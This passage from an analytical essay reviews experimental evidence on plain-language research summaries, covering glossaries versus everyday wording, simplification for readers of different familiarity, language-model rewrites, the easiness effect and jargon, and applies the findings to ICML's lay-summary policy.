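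Using only two papers is a more serious limit, and adding participants wouldn't have fixed it. One paper describes a way to capture cells in which HIV lies dormant. The other explains how the virus has lost certain pairs of letters from its genetic code, which helps it avoid a defence in human cells. Scores for the two published abstracts differed significantly, and Bredbenner and Simon suspect that the second paper demands more background in biology. If two papers on the same virus can differ this much, their average is a poor guide to the result for a third.

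The lay summaries were also much better than most. They were 422 and 433 words long, more than twice ICML's limit, and scored 63 and 58 on the Flesch scale, compared with 24 and 15 for the abstracts. Few published lay summaries come near the plain-English threshold of 60. The videos used the lay summaries as their scripts, and Bredbenner had already made several videos of this kind for the journal *Cell*. So the experiment suggests what a careful, practised writer can achieve, and authors who write a summary in an hour after acceptance will probably do worse.

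The question on perceived understanding measured a gain, so an HIV researcher who already understood everything should have answered "not at all". The ratings predicted quiz scores poorly. For the paper on dormant cells, the correlation was about 0.2 among people who saw the lay summary or the video, so the ratings accounted for only about 4% or 5% of the variation in scores. Among people who saw the abstract or the graphic, the correlation was not significant. The correlation was stronger for the paper on the genetic code and appeared in all four formats.

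### Which features help readers learn

The best evidence on what makes a lay summary effective comes from two German trials reported in *How to Put It Plainly?* (2021). Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues recruited 2,288 people for the first and 2,211 for the second, with quotas to balance age, gender and schooling. Each participant read two lay summaries of psychological meta-analyses, spending at least three minutes on each, and answered one question per summary to test whether they had understood its key message. Each question had four possible answers, so a guesser would be right 25% of the time.

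The first trial included three ways of handling technical terms. One group of readers got summaries that left the terms unexplained, a second got the same terms with a glossary at the end, and a third got everyday wording instead. For instance, "secure attachment" could become "feeling safe in relationships".

| Technical terms | Rated "understandable" (1 to 8) | Key message correct |
|---|---|---|
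| Left unexplained | 4.6 | 63.6% |
| Explained in a glossary | 5.4 | 62.0% |
| Replaced with everyday words | 5.3 | 68.8% |

The glossary raised perceived understanding as much as everyday wording did, but readers who had it answered no more questions correctly than readers who got no explanation. Someone who surveyed readers without testing them, as Rangarajan and Krishnan propose to do for NeurIPS, would have judged the glossary a success.

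Everyday wording modestly improved tested comprehension. After correcting for guessing, about 58% of readers knew the key message, compared with 51% when terms went unexplained. The evidence for this difference is borderline. A two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.051, just over the usual limit of 0.05, and the result counts as significant only because Kerwer and colleagues had predicted its direction in advance. The evidence that everyday wording works better than a glossary is stronger, with a p-value of 0.012.

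Kerwer and colleagues explain the glossary's failure with cognitive load theory, which is based on the fact that people can hold only a little information in mind at once. Jumping between the text and a list of definitions uses up some of that capacity. Explanations that pop up next to the term might work better, but the trial didn't include any.

When a summary replaces a term, readers don't learn it, so they are no better prepared to meet it elsewhere. The question on the key message couldn't detect this drawback. It hardly matters for the many NeurIPS acronyms that appear in only a handful of abstracts, but it does matter for a word like "benchmark" (a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems), which turns up constantly in news about AI.

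Readers learned from a short explanation of the kind of evidence being summarized. When a summary stated that a meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, 45.9% of readers knew what the researchers had done, compared with 35.5% when it did not. Readers who saw the statement were also slightly more inclined to trust the meta-analysis over a newer single study that contradicted it, and the statement did not measurably worsen other outcomes. Details of how the original studies had measured things made the summaries seem harder and had no significant effect on knowledge of the key message.

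The second trial focused on statistics and admitted only people with some interest in psychological research. Kerwer and colleagues gave the size of an effect in words, such as "a medium-sized relationship", as a number, such as a correlation of 0.40, or both. Some versions also had a glossary of statistical terms. The simple summaries reported a single effect, while the complex ones reported several or described how an effect varied with circumstances.

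| How the summary gave the size of the effect | Correct, simple summaries | Correct, complex summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 76.4% | 69.3% |
| Number and words | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Number and glossary | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Number, words and glossary | 72.4% | 61.8% |

Knowledge dropped significantly only when complex summaries had all three elements. Kerwer and colleagues attribute this to overload. They may be right, but then a number with a glossary should also have done some harm. It did none, so the drop could be partly due to chance. The effect on ratings was more consistent. Readers gave summaries with a statistical glossary lower ratings for understanding, whether the summaries were simple or complex.

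The top two rows of the table show that adding the number to the words made no significant difference to what readers learned or how they rated the text. Stoll and colleagues found that some guidelines for lay summaries rule out all numbers while others require specific ones, usually without citing evidence. Based on these results, a writer can include the main figure if they also state plainly what it means.

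An explanation can also mislead readers. Kerwer and colleagues added a statement to some summaries that meta-analyses can reveal when an effect is stronger or weaker. Correct answers fell from 70.1% to 64.8% when complex summaries included this explanation. One of these summaries reported that the researchers had looked for such a difference and found none. Kerwer and colleagues suspect that readers, having just learned that meta-analyses can reveal such differences, assumed that this one had.

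The subject mattered more than any of these writing choices. In the first trial, replacing technical terms raised the odds of a correct answer by about two fifths. Moving from one summary on psychological resilience to another that described a more complicated analysis cut the odds by about two thirds. Each summary had its own question, and some questions were probably harder than others. Still, good wording seems to offset only part of the difficulty of a complicated result.

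Kerwer and colleagues turned their findings into five rules: replace technical terms, explain what a meta-analysis is, say little about how the studies measured things, limit statistical detail, and break up complex summaries with bullet points or bold type. The formatting rule is based only on readers' ratings, because formatting had no effect on how many questions they answered correctly.

More recent studies add detail to these findings but largely agree with them. *Equivalent user experience and improved community augmented meta-analyses knowledge* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2024) compared summaries written under two versions of a guideline. The 2,041 German-speaking readers rated the summaries about the same. But when a summary explained community augmented meta-analyses, which researchers can keep adding new studies to, readers answered more questions about them correctly. Kerwer's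 study of 2,451 people had a similar result for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than negative ones. Readers in that study found summaries that reported more effects less pleasant to read, but learned as much from them.

For *A very first clue on the subject*, Breuer, Stoll and colleagues (2026) later held focus groups with 15 laypeople, six practitioners and five science communicators to find out what they want from such summaries. Much of this research, including the review by Stoll and colleagues, comes from one institute, the Leibniz Institute for Psychology in Trier, which also writes the guidelines it tests. The large samples and preregistered hypotheses are reassuring, but replications by other groups would be welcome.

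### Would the same hold for machine learning?

None of these experiments used a machine-learning paper, so any conclusion about ICML's summaries depends on how similar the fields are. The findings about reading itself are the most likely to apply. A reader who has to jump to a glossary loses track of the text whether the subject is resilience or neural networks, and there is no obvious reason why unexplained terms would do less harm in machine learning than in psychology. The gap between perceived understanding and tested comprehension should also appear in machine learning, since studies have found it in both biology and psychology.

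It is less clear that replacing technical terms would work as well. Kerwer and colleagues point out that medicine often has strange words for familiar things. They cite a review titled "Salvage systemic therapy for advanced gastric and oesophago-gastric junction adenocarcinoma", whose plain version is about treatments for stomach cancer after standard chemotherapy has failed. Almost everyone knows what stomach cancer is, so translating the term is enough.

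Psychologists more often give special meanings to familiar words, such as "attachment" and "attention". Machine learning researchers have also borrowed "attention", for a calculation that sets how much weight a language model gives to each part of a text as it processes the rest. Readers who meet an unfamiliar word can at least tell that they are missing something, but they are likely to assume that "attention", "learning" or "memorization" has its everyday meaning and carry on.

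A quiz on a machine-learning summary would therefore have to check whether readers took away the wrong meaning. For ICML's prize-winning paper on memorization, one could ask whether someone who inspects the finished program would necessarily be able to recover its training examples. The correct answer is no, but a reader who remembers the summary's homework analogy would probably answer yes, and might be quite confident.

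Machine learning also has many terms, such as "Lipschitz-bounded", for concepts that have no everyday equivalent. The writer has to explain these concepts or leave them out, and 200 words don't allow for much explaining. The lay summaries that did well in these experiments had more space. Bredbenner and Simon's texts were 400 words long and Cochrane allows up to 700, so part of the benefit may come from the length.

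Numbers may also be harder to convey. The absolute numbers in Santesso and colleagues' table described benefits and harms to patients, which readers can compare with their own experience. They have nothing to compare with a benchmark score, like the 41% for scenes in ICML's example on image recognition.

In the German trials, a phrase like "medium-sized" was enough for readers to interpret a number, but psychologists have conventional thresholds for what counts as medium. Machine learning has no equivalent, so authors would be deciding for themselves how to label their own results. The best previous score, or a person's score on the same task, would be a safer guide for readers.

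Results in machine learning also go out of date faster. A new method may hold the best score on a benchmark for only a few months, whereas a systematic review of a medical treatment often stays useful for years. Answers on a comprehension test are marked against the paper, so a reader who learns from an old summary that a method beats all others gets full marks for a belief that is no longer true. Summaries could address this by dating their claims. The results on publication bias and community augmented meta-analyses suggest that readers pick up what a summary states outright, so many would probably take in a sentence such as "This was the best result as of June 2025."

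Most of these trials also used summaries of reviews or meta-analyses, which combine many studies, whereas ICML's summaries describe single papers. The evidence on single papers comes mainly from *Straight From the Scientist’s Mouth* and from Bredbenner and Simon, with about 700 participants in total. Explaining what kind of evidence a text contains should be at least as useful for single papers as for reviews, because readers may not know that one experiment on one benchmark is weaker evidence than a result that several groups have repeated. None of these trials tested such an explanation.

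Machine-learning researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning readers to either the abstract or the lay summary of ICML papers, thousands of which have both. If the effect is about as large as that of replacing technical terms in the first German trial, detecting it would take about 1,300 readers per group if each answered one question, or fewer if each answered several. The experimenter should spread readers over dozens of papers, because results from two or three could easily reflect the choice of papers.

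The questions should cover uncertainty too. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (2025) reports two trials, in the United States and Norway, that could serve as a model. Readers saw one of six summaries of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19 infection, each expressing uncertainty differently. They then answered questions about benefits, harms and whether the evidence was sufficient. Experiments like this remain unusual even for summaries written by language models. Guo (2025) notes that researchers have mostly judged those summaries by automated scores or subjective ratings.

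Such an experiment should also have a group that answers the questions without reading anything. Many people already have firm ideas about AI from using chatbots or following the news. Someone who believes that chatbots copy their training data would correctly answer that some algorithms have to memorize, without learning anything from the summary.

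## Which readers gain, and which lose by simplification?

Readers of lay summaries differ in what they already know and what they need. Some members of the public only want the gist, while an official drafting rules for AI needs to know when a result holds. Journalists need to work out what is new and whom to ask about it. Scientists from other fields understand experiments but not the field's vocabulary, and they may want to use the method. An experiment that reports only the average across readers can hide a large benefit for some and none for others.

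### One paper at three levels

*Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) sorted readers by how familiar they were with a paper's topic. Its three experiments, each with about 200 American crowd workers, used ten papers widely discussed on Reddit's science forum, on topics from public policy to nanotechnology.

In the first experiment, a professional science writer summarised each paper twice, once for a high-school student and once for a college-educated adult. A third version consisted of sentences from the paper. Each participant read summaries of three different papers, one at each level. They rated from 1 to 5 how easy each text was, how confident they were of understanding it and how interesting they found it. They also rated their familiarity with the topic from 1 (had never heard of it) to 5 (had written research papers on it). Participants took no comprehension test,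 so the experiment measured only how well they thought they understood the texts, not how well they did.

In the second experiment, the language model GPT-3 wrote the two simpler versions and was free to drop details. In the third, the newer GPT-3.5 rewrote the paper's sentences one at a time and was told to explain each detail instead of removing it. August and colleagues replaced any passages where they found factual errors.

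The table shows how many points higher readers rated the plainest version than the paper's own sentences. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Writer of the plainest version | Familiarity | Number of ratings | Ease | Understanding | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science writer | 1 | 359 | 1.49* | 1.16* | 0.94* |
| Science writer | 2 | 115 | 0.78* | 0.69* | 0.30 |
| Science writer | 3 | 97 | 0.70* | 0.39 | −0.01 |
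| Science writer | 4 | 26 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3, free to cut | 1 | 150 | 1.64* | 1.10* | 0.91* |
| GPT-3, free to cut | 2 | 72 | 0.66* | 0.63* | 0.13 |
| GPT-3, free to cut | 3 | 132 | 0.32 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| GPT-3, free to cut | 4 | 165 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| GPT-3, free to cut | 5 | 54 | 0.09 | −0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5, keeping details | 1 | 297 | 0.36* | 0.42* | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5, keeping details | 2 | 134 | 0.67* | 0.17 | 0.34 |
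| GPT-3.5, keeping details | 3 | 134 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.17 |
| GPT-3.5, keeping details | 4 | 39 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

People who had never heard of the topic gained most. On a five-point scale, they rated the science writer's plainest version 1.5 points easier than the original sentences and nearly a point more interesting. People at level 3 of familiarity with the topic found it somewhat easier but no more interesting.

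August and colleagues also calculated an overall gain in ease of 0.89 points for the first experiment. This is the simple average of the four groups' gains, so the 26 ratings from the most familiar readers count as much as the 359 from newcomers. Weighting the groups by size gives about 1.19. Neither number would apply to an audience with a different mix of readers.

The evidence on readers at levels 4 and 5 is weaker than it looks. The first and third experiments had few such readers. The second had many, and they rated the versions almost equally, but some of them were probably careless. Someone who clicks 4 or 5 on every question will look like an expert who is indifferent to simplification. In 54 of the second experiment's 573 ratings, participants claimed to have written research papers on the topic, compared with none in the first experiment and five of 609 in the third, although the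 ten papers were the same. The second experiment was also the only one that accepted workers without the platform's special qualification for reliability.

### What the plain versions cost

August and colleagues listed the separate facts in the paper's sentences and counted how many remained in each simplified version. The science writer's plainest version kept 48% of the facts and the middle version kept 56%. GPT-3's plainest version kept 42%. Findings were lost most often, as in the biomedical lay summaries that Goldsack and colleagues analysed.

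When a simplified version drops a fact, some readers lose more than others. One of the ten papers describes "nanorgs", living cells combined with nanoscale materials. The original presents them as possible microbial factories for biofuels and chemicals. The matching sentence in the science writer's plainest version mentions only "far-ranging applications for medicine". An energy researcher who read that sentence would have no reason to keep reading.

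The third experiment held the information nearly constant, and its plainest version kept 98% of the facts. Explaining them took 1,005 words on average, about twice the length of the original sentences and five times ICML's limit. Newcomers still found this version easier, but by 0.36 points instead of 1.49, and they no longer found it significantly more interesting. Harder vocabulary can't explain the drop, because about 37% of the words were outside the 1,000 most common in English, compared with 43% in the science writer's plainest version, which was about a third as long. Much of the appeal of a simple summary therefore seems to be its short length, though the comparison is rough because different people took part in each experiment.

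August and colleagues conclude that long, plain summaries help only the readers who know least. But in their data, readers at level 2 also found these summaries easier, though they felt no more confident that they understood them.

Plain writing may also lose the attention of readers who know the topic. Each summary had five sections that readers had to click to open. In the first experiment, the readers most familiar with the topic skipped 0.68 more sections in the plainest version than in the original sentences, and in the second they skipped 0.90 more. August and colleagues suggest that these readers were bored or found the text condescending. However, the first figure comes from 26 ratings, and the second from 54 ratings by people who said they had published on the topic. In the third experiment, only readers at familiarity level 3 skipped more sections, and they did so in the middle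 version, not the plainest.

August and colleagues worry most that readers skip the section on a study's limitations, which made up 25% of all skipped sections. If readers skipped the five sections at random, it would make up 20%. There is therefore good evidence that simplifying loses information, but only a possibility that it also reduces readers' attention.

ICML also hopes that lay summaries will draw people to the papers, but the results conflict on whether they do. In the third experiment, newcomers asked for the original paper 11 percentage points more often after reading the plainest version than after reading the paper's own sentences. In the first experiment, readers at level 2 asked for it 18 points less often.

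### Scientists from other fields

The study closest to machine learning is *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, July 2026). Im and Färber had the language model GPT-4o-mini simplify expert-written summaries of highly cited papers in computational linguistics, which develops programs that process human language. Readers from technical and scientific disciplines other than computer science then compared each original summary with its simplified version.

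These readers preferred the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments and for simplicity in 70. They were less impressed by how natural its English sounded, seeing no difference in 42 judgments and preferring the original in 14.

Readers' preferences don't measure how well they understood the text, and readers were told to consider "easier words" when answering the question on understanding, which favours the simplified text. It is also hard for outsiders to notice when a replacement changes the meaning, as several do in Im and Färber's examples.

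| Original | Simplified | What the change loses |
|---|---|---|
| "computational lexicon" | "computer-based dictionary" | The lexicon supplies programs with facts about words, but readers may picture a dictionary for people |
| "latent variables" | "hidden elements" | Latent variables are quantities that a statistical model infers because the data don't record them |
| "arbitrary threshold" | "chosen limit" | The warning that another cut-off might have been just as reasonable |
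| Correctness "is not intuitively clear" | Correctness "is not easy to understand" | The problem is deciding what counts as a correct translation, not grasping a difficult idea |
| 86.6% (F1) | "accuracy of 86.6%" | F1 combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds |

The last change is the most misleading. The number is an F1 score for a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, and such a program can score 86.6% while making at least one mistake in most sentences. A reader would probably assume that the program analysed 86.6% of sentences correctly.

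Replacing "latent variables" may also have been a mistake because psychologists, economists and statisticians use the same term. The model swapped a phrase that many scientists outside the field know for one they can't look up. These readers need explanations of the terms their fields don't share with AI research, but a model told to simplify for "the general public", as this one was, will remove the shared terms too.

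Elsewhere the model kept the technical term next to the plain wording, as in "very complex and difficult (NP-hard)". A mathematician can tell from the term in brackets that no efficient exact method is known, and everyone else has only one extra word to read.

Computer scientists later edited 47 of the simplified summaries, restoring terms such as "computational lexicon" while keeping some of the model's clearer phrasing. The edited texts were harder to read by the Flesch score, which fell from 48.5 to 40.9. Im and Färber didn't test them on outside readers, so it's unclear whether the added precision made them harder to follow in practice.

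### Who reads lay summaries in practice

The best-known figures come from *eLife*'s 2016 survey, the source of the six-to-one ratio that Bredbenner and Simon cite. Of the 313 digest readers who responded, 271 worked or studied in the life sciences or biomedicine, and more than half of those were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Not all of the other 42 were lay readers, since many worked in education, science policy, communication or publishing. The group also included dancers, patient advocates and retired people.

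The journal advertised the survey on its own website and social media, so it mainly reached people who already followed a scientific journal. The true share of non-scientists could be higher. But few people outside research visit a journal's website, and respondents asked *eLife* to make digests easier to find for those who didn't want the full paper. In 2018 the journal gave digests their own section of the website (Packer, 2018, *eLife Latest*).

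Hadland, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Use of plain language summaries by healthcare professionals*, emailed a survey to 5,141 health professionals who had contributed to articles sponsored by three drug companies. Fewer than 4% replied, so the respondents may not be typical even of this group. Of the 126 who had used lay summaries, 76% did so to understand an article quickly and 33% to keep up with topics outside their speciality. About a third used them when dealing with patients, and a similar share gave them to patients to read.

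These are expert readers, and most of them wanted to save time. Language may matter too, since 60% of all respondents didn't speak English as their first language. Among the users, 71% had come across lay summaries by chance next to the full article, where someone who never opens a research article wouldn't see them.

For *What do editors of medical journals think about opportunities and barriers* (2026), Gainey, McCaffery and Muscat interviewed 20 editors and publishing staff, who complained that they had no readership data. One publisher explained that open access makes it very hard to track who reads a summary. The editors also disagreed about who counts as a "non-expert". Some meant doctors and researchers from other specialities, policymakers and journalists, while others included anyone.

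ICML does not appear to have published readership figures either. Kamath and colleagues report that the conference had 87,433 followers on X by the end of their term and that its LinkedIn following had more than doubled to 25,842. Most of these followers are probably researchers, and the counts don't show whether any of them read a lay summary.

If ICML's readers resemble *eLife*'s, the policy mostly serves scientists, even though ICML justifies it as a service to society. It could still be worthwhile, because machine learning has so many subfields that most people at the conference are outsiders to most of the papers. The public may also benefit indirectly, because a journalist who understands a summary can explain the result to far more people than will read the summary. ICML's advice to write so that a science journalist could understand suits this purpose. But journalists and scientists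 both need the main result, its size and its limits, which ICML's three-step formula leaves out.

To serve the public directly, ICML would have to bring the summaries to people who don't read papers. Some of the medical publishers that Gainey and colleagues interviewed send theirs to patient groups, which can share them with members. ICML could send its summaries to teachers' associations, trade unions or groups representing people affected by a particular system.

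### The case for more than one version

August and colleagues recommend giving the plainest text to people new to a topic, while people who know it well can have sentences from the paper. They would reserve long summaries that explain every detail for cases where completeness is essential, such as when a patient discusses treatment with a doctor.

Their first experiment gives a good reason to offer a version between the original and the plainest. For readers at level 2, the science writer's middle version was 0.68 points easier than the original sentences, and the plainest version added only another 0.10. The middle version also kept more of the facts. Newcomers found the plainest version 0.55 points easier than the middle one. GPT-3's middle versions gave level 2 readers no significant benefit, perhaps because GPT-3 copied many passages from the original.

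Patients with a chronic illness, who are rarely new to the subject, may also prefer the middle level. Martínez Silvagnoli, Shepherd and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Readability and Format of Plain Language Summaries for Medical Research Articles*, tested summaries of drug trials for chronic diseases. The Publication Plan, a news site on medical publishing, reports that the 167 patients and carers surveyed liked infographics best, followed by text of medium complexity, and disliked oversimplified text.

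Still, one good text can suit a mixed audience. In *eLife*'s survey, 80% of life scientists and 90% of other readers thought the language of the digests was "just right", and in Bredbenner and Simon's HIV experiment even scientists felt they understood more after reading a lay summary than after reading an abstract. Experienced writers produced both sets of texts, usually with more room than ICML allows. Authors with less skill and less space are more likely to have to favour some readers over others.

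Every ICML paper already has an abstract and a lay summary. Scientists from other subfields fall between the audiences for these two versions, and Rangarajan and Krishnan's proposal for NeurIPS would serve them. One editor told Gainey and colleagues that experienced staff needed three to five hours to write one summary. At three hours each, writing a third version for all 6,552 accepted papers listed on the ICML (2026) fact sheet would take nearly 20,000 hours.

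Divided among the authors, that is half a day's work per paper, which is little compared with the research. Checking the summaries would be harder, since two summaries of the same paper could contradict each other. Language models can draft extra versions or tailor one to a single reader, but August and colleagues would still have an expert check each text before anyone relies on it.

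## Do easy texts make readers too sure of themselves?

People who read an easier account of a piece of research tend to believe it more, feel more confident in their own judgment of it and see less need to ask an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. Lay summaries are designed to be easier than abstracts, so the effect might be a drawback of publishing them, but only if readers end up trusting a claim more than the evidence justifies, or themselves more than their knowledge justifies. Few experiments have checked for either. Most of the research comes from medicine, climate science and psychology, and none of the experiments described here used a machine-learning paper.

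### How ease could mislead

*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes one of the early experiments. Volunteers read short arguments for medical claims, either full of technical terms or with those terms translated into everyday words. Readers of the easy version agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgment more and were less keen to consult an expert. Many of the early experiments used made-up claims so that nobody could have an opinion beforehand. A made-up claim has no correct answer, though, so these experiments could show that easy texts persuade readers, but not that the readers were wrong to be persuaded.

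In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) give two possible explanations. One is that readers mistake a simple text for a simple subject. After easily following 200 words about a drug trial, they conclude that the trial itself is simple enough for them to judge. The other is fluency, the feeling of ease while reading. Words that are easy to read seem familiar, and people tend to treat familiarity as a sign that a statement is true and that they know the subject.

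When experimenters told readers that the subject was complicated, the effect weakened but didn't disappear. This suggests that misjudging the subject is only part of the cause, and that fluency may be another. But fluency doesn't explain everything either. Salzmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read abstracts more slowly in a serif typeface than in a sans-serif one, yet thought the serif versions were clearer and scientifically better.

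### Tabloid articles, lay summaries and cartoons

In *When science becomes too easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) tested the effect with real articles instead of specially written ones. Fradera (2017) describes the design in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*. The participants were 73 Germans with an average age of 34 and varied educational backgrounds. Four times, each participant imagined that a friend wanted to know whether a health claim was true, such as that eating chillies lowers blood pressure, and then read an article about relevant research. Two of the articles came from outlets for experts, such as Springer Medizin, and two from the mainstream press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. The experimenters reproduced the articles word for word but hid their sources.

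Readers found both kinds of article credible and believed the claims more after reading either. But after a popular article, they agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their judgment and were less likely to say they needed an expert. In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, the researchers suggest that a simplified account may give readers the impression that they already have a fairly complete picture.

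Using real articles makes the result more relevant to everyday reading but harder to interpret. A tabloid writer may leave out a study's weaknesses or state its conclusion more firmly, and either would increase agreement even if the article were no easier to read. The experiment therefore shows how popular articles affect readers, but not how much of the effect is due to ease of reading.

The results for lay summaries are similar. Readers in *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth* found lay summaries more credible than abstracts and felt more able to make a decision based on them. Salzmann and colleagues add that these readers were more interested in getting the full article. This interest is hard to reconcile with the idea that an easy summary makes people feel they know enough.

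Salzmann and colleagues turned four of the same abstracts and their lay summaries into animated videos of about two minutes each, with a narrator reading the text word for word. The 179 students, none of whom were studying psychology, each watched either the four plain videos or the four technical ones. After each video, they rated several statements from 1 (do not agree at all) to 7 (totally agree).

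| Statement | Plain videos | Technical videos |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 |
| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is right | 3.52 | 3.11 |
| I can make a decision without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. The plain videos therefore produced two of the three parts of the easiness effect. But the midpoint of the scale is 4, so even students who had seen the plain videos tended to disagree that they could evaluate the study, and disagreed even more strongly that they could decide without further information. They were more confident than the other group but still not too sure of themselves. They were also just as likely to say they would look for the paper or watch another video on the subject.

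### Warnings

Salzmann and colleagues also tried to prevent the easiness effect. Before reading the summaries, some students watched a four-and-a-half-minute cartoon that explained the effect, its causes and its dangers, and suggested ways to resist it. The cartoon made no significant difference to any ratings. Average trust in the summaries was 4.75 among students who had seen it and 4.90 among those who hadn't.

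The experiment was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so a small benefit remains possible. Several of the training videos that have reduced other biases ran for half an hour or more and included everyday scenarios. Few people would watch a video that long before reading a 200-word summary.

Other warnings have partly worked. When experimenters told readers that a claim was controversial, the easy text had less influence on how much they agreed with it and trusted their own decision, but just as much on how credible they found it and whether they wanted to consult an expert. Attributing the text to a source with low credibility did not remove the effect either.

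The most useful warning so far seems to be a label stating that independent fact-checkers dispute the content. In an experiment with false but plausible claims, readers who saw the label believed the claims less and were keener to consult an expert. That added scepticism is surely what matters, although in the literature the result counts as another failure to remove the easiness effect, because easy texts remained more persuasive than difficult ones. The label also gave readers information about the particular claim, as a caveat does, whereas the cartoon only described their own psychology.

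### What readers already believe

Most people have some opinion about AI before they read about it, so experiments with made-up medical claims may not predict well how they would respond to a lay summary from ICML. Scharrer and colleagues studied prior beliefs in their 2021 experiment with 43 German students who were convinced that humans are the main cause of climate change. Each student read four short texts about its causes. Two fitted this belief, attributing climate change to methane emissions or deforestation, and two attributed it to natural causes, such as changes in solar activity. One text of each kind was easy and one was difficult.

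When a text fitted students' existing beliefs, they rated its author much more credible if it was easy (5.40 out of 7) than if it was difficult (3.95). When the text contradicted their beliefs, the ratings were 3.26 and 3.02, a difference that could be due to chance. Students' trust in their own judgment followed the same pattern. So did their wish to consult an expert, which was weakest after an easy text that fitted their beliefs. (The article's prose reverses this last result, but its table of averages is clear.) Scharrer and colleagues conclude that ease matters only for claims people are already inclined to accept.

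Their figures for agreement fit that conclusion less well. Students rated their agreement with each claim on the same seven-point scale before and after reading.

| Text | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits beliefs, easy | 5.58 | 5.63 | +0.05 |
| Fits beliefs, difficult | 5.30 | 4.79 | −0.51 |
| Contradicts beliefs, easy | 2.63 | 3.16 | +0.53 |
| Contradicts beliefs, difficult | 2.88 | 2.95 | +0.07 |

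Measured by change, easy texts did better than difficult ones by 0.56 points when the claim fitted students' beliefs and by 0.46 points when it didn't. These numbers are rough, with only 43 participants, but they give little reason to think that prior beliefs make people less open to an easy text's influence.

When students already accepted a claim, the easy text barely raised their agreement, while the difficult text lowered it. Those claims were largely right, so the difficult, technical text moved readers away from the truth. When the claim was wrong, the easy text moved students half a point toward accepting it. Experiments that measure belief only after reading can't separate these two cases, so both look like easy texts making people more credulous.

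Students wrote letters to an imaginary friend explaining their judgments. About a third of those who had read a difficult text mentioned that it was hard to understand, while at most 14% of those who had read an easy text mentioned that it was easy. People seem to notice difficulty and treat it as a reason for doubt, but they rarely mention ease.

### A large study in which ease made no difference

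The largest experiment to vary ease directly found that readers trusted easier texts no more than harder ones. In *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023) had 1,467 people without specialist training each read four short research summaries, varying separately how easy the text was and how scientific its style was. A more scientific style made readers trust both the text and its authors more, but ease made no difference, whatever the style.

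Jonas and Kerwer's own group had found lay summaries more credible than abstracts two years earlier, so the conflicting results don't come from rival groups. The experiment was also many times larger than Scharrer's or Salzmann's. If ease had raised trust in these summaries by close to the 0.6 points seen with Salzmann's videos, 1,467 readers should have been more than enough to detect it.

The findings probably conflict partly because the studies used different materials. Abstracts and lay summaries differ in length and background information as well as ease of reading, so readers may have trusted the lay summaries more because they gave a fuller argument. Jonas and colleagues compared lay summaries with each other, which removes most of these differences.

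It may also have removed most of the difficulty. If even the harder summaries were fairly readable, few readers would have struggled enough to become suspicious. In the climate experiment, the difficult texts were dense with technical terms and abbreviations, and test readers rated the two versions between 1.6 and 2.7 standard deviations apart in comprehensibility. But Salzmann's plain and technical videos were only 0.67 standard deviations apart, and trust still differed. Extra content can't explain the results of Scharrer's experiments either, because the easy and difficult versions made the same argument. Each explanation may account for some of the results, but neither accounts for all of them.

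The experiments also measured different things. Jonas and colleagues asked about trust in a text and its authors, which is only the first part of the easiness effect. Their result doesn't show whether easy texts make people more confident in their own judgment or less willing to ask an expert. Even on the first part, a reader may trust a text without being convinced by its claim, or the reverse.

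A text can be both scientific in style and easy to read. Jonas and Rosman (2023), in *Is the Influence of Author and Text Scientificness on Trustworthiness Mediated*, count references, precise descriptions of methods and a neutral tone among the features of a scientific style, and a writer can include all three while using everyday words. But trust based on style isn't necessarily better founded than trust based on ease. A precise description of the method gives readers something to check, while a neutral tone gives them nothing to check and is as available to authors with weak results as to anyone else.

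### Jargon as a filler

Jargon can make a bad explanation more satisfying, even when readers understand it less. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. In the first three, people rated explanations of phenomena such as the light some sweets give off when crushed. The circular explanation was merely that crushing the sweet can produce light. The complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar creates static electricity, which discharges, and that the sweet absorbs the energy and releases it as visible light. A minimal explanation fell between the two.

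Each explanation also came in two versions with jargon, such as "charged leptons". One version added the jargon to the plain text, and the other replaced plain words with it. The table shows how many points the jargon changed the average rating by, with an asterisk for statistically significant changes.

| Explanation | Satisfying, jargon added | Satisfying, jargon replacing words | Comprehensible, jargon added | Comprehensible, jargon replacing words |
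|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68* | +0.40* | −0.10 | −0.48* |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31* | −0.60* | −0.94* |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39* | −0.55* | −0.83* |

Jargon helped only the circular explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo theorize that people notice when an explanation has a gap, but assume that an unfamiliar technical term fills it. One of their examples is the claim that scented candles cause bladder cancer through changes in "base excision repair mechanisms". Readers who don't know what these are assume that they must connect the candles to the cancer.

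Later experiments support this. People thought circular explanations had fewer gaps when they contained jargon, and this accounted for much or all of the increase in satisfaction. The effect also appeared with invented words, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", so readers can't have been learning anything from the terms. The result held when the explanations appeared as social media posts.

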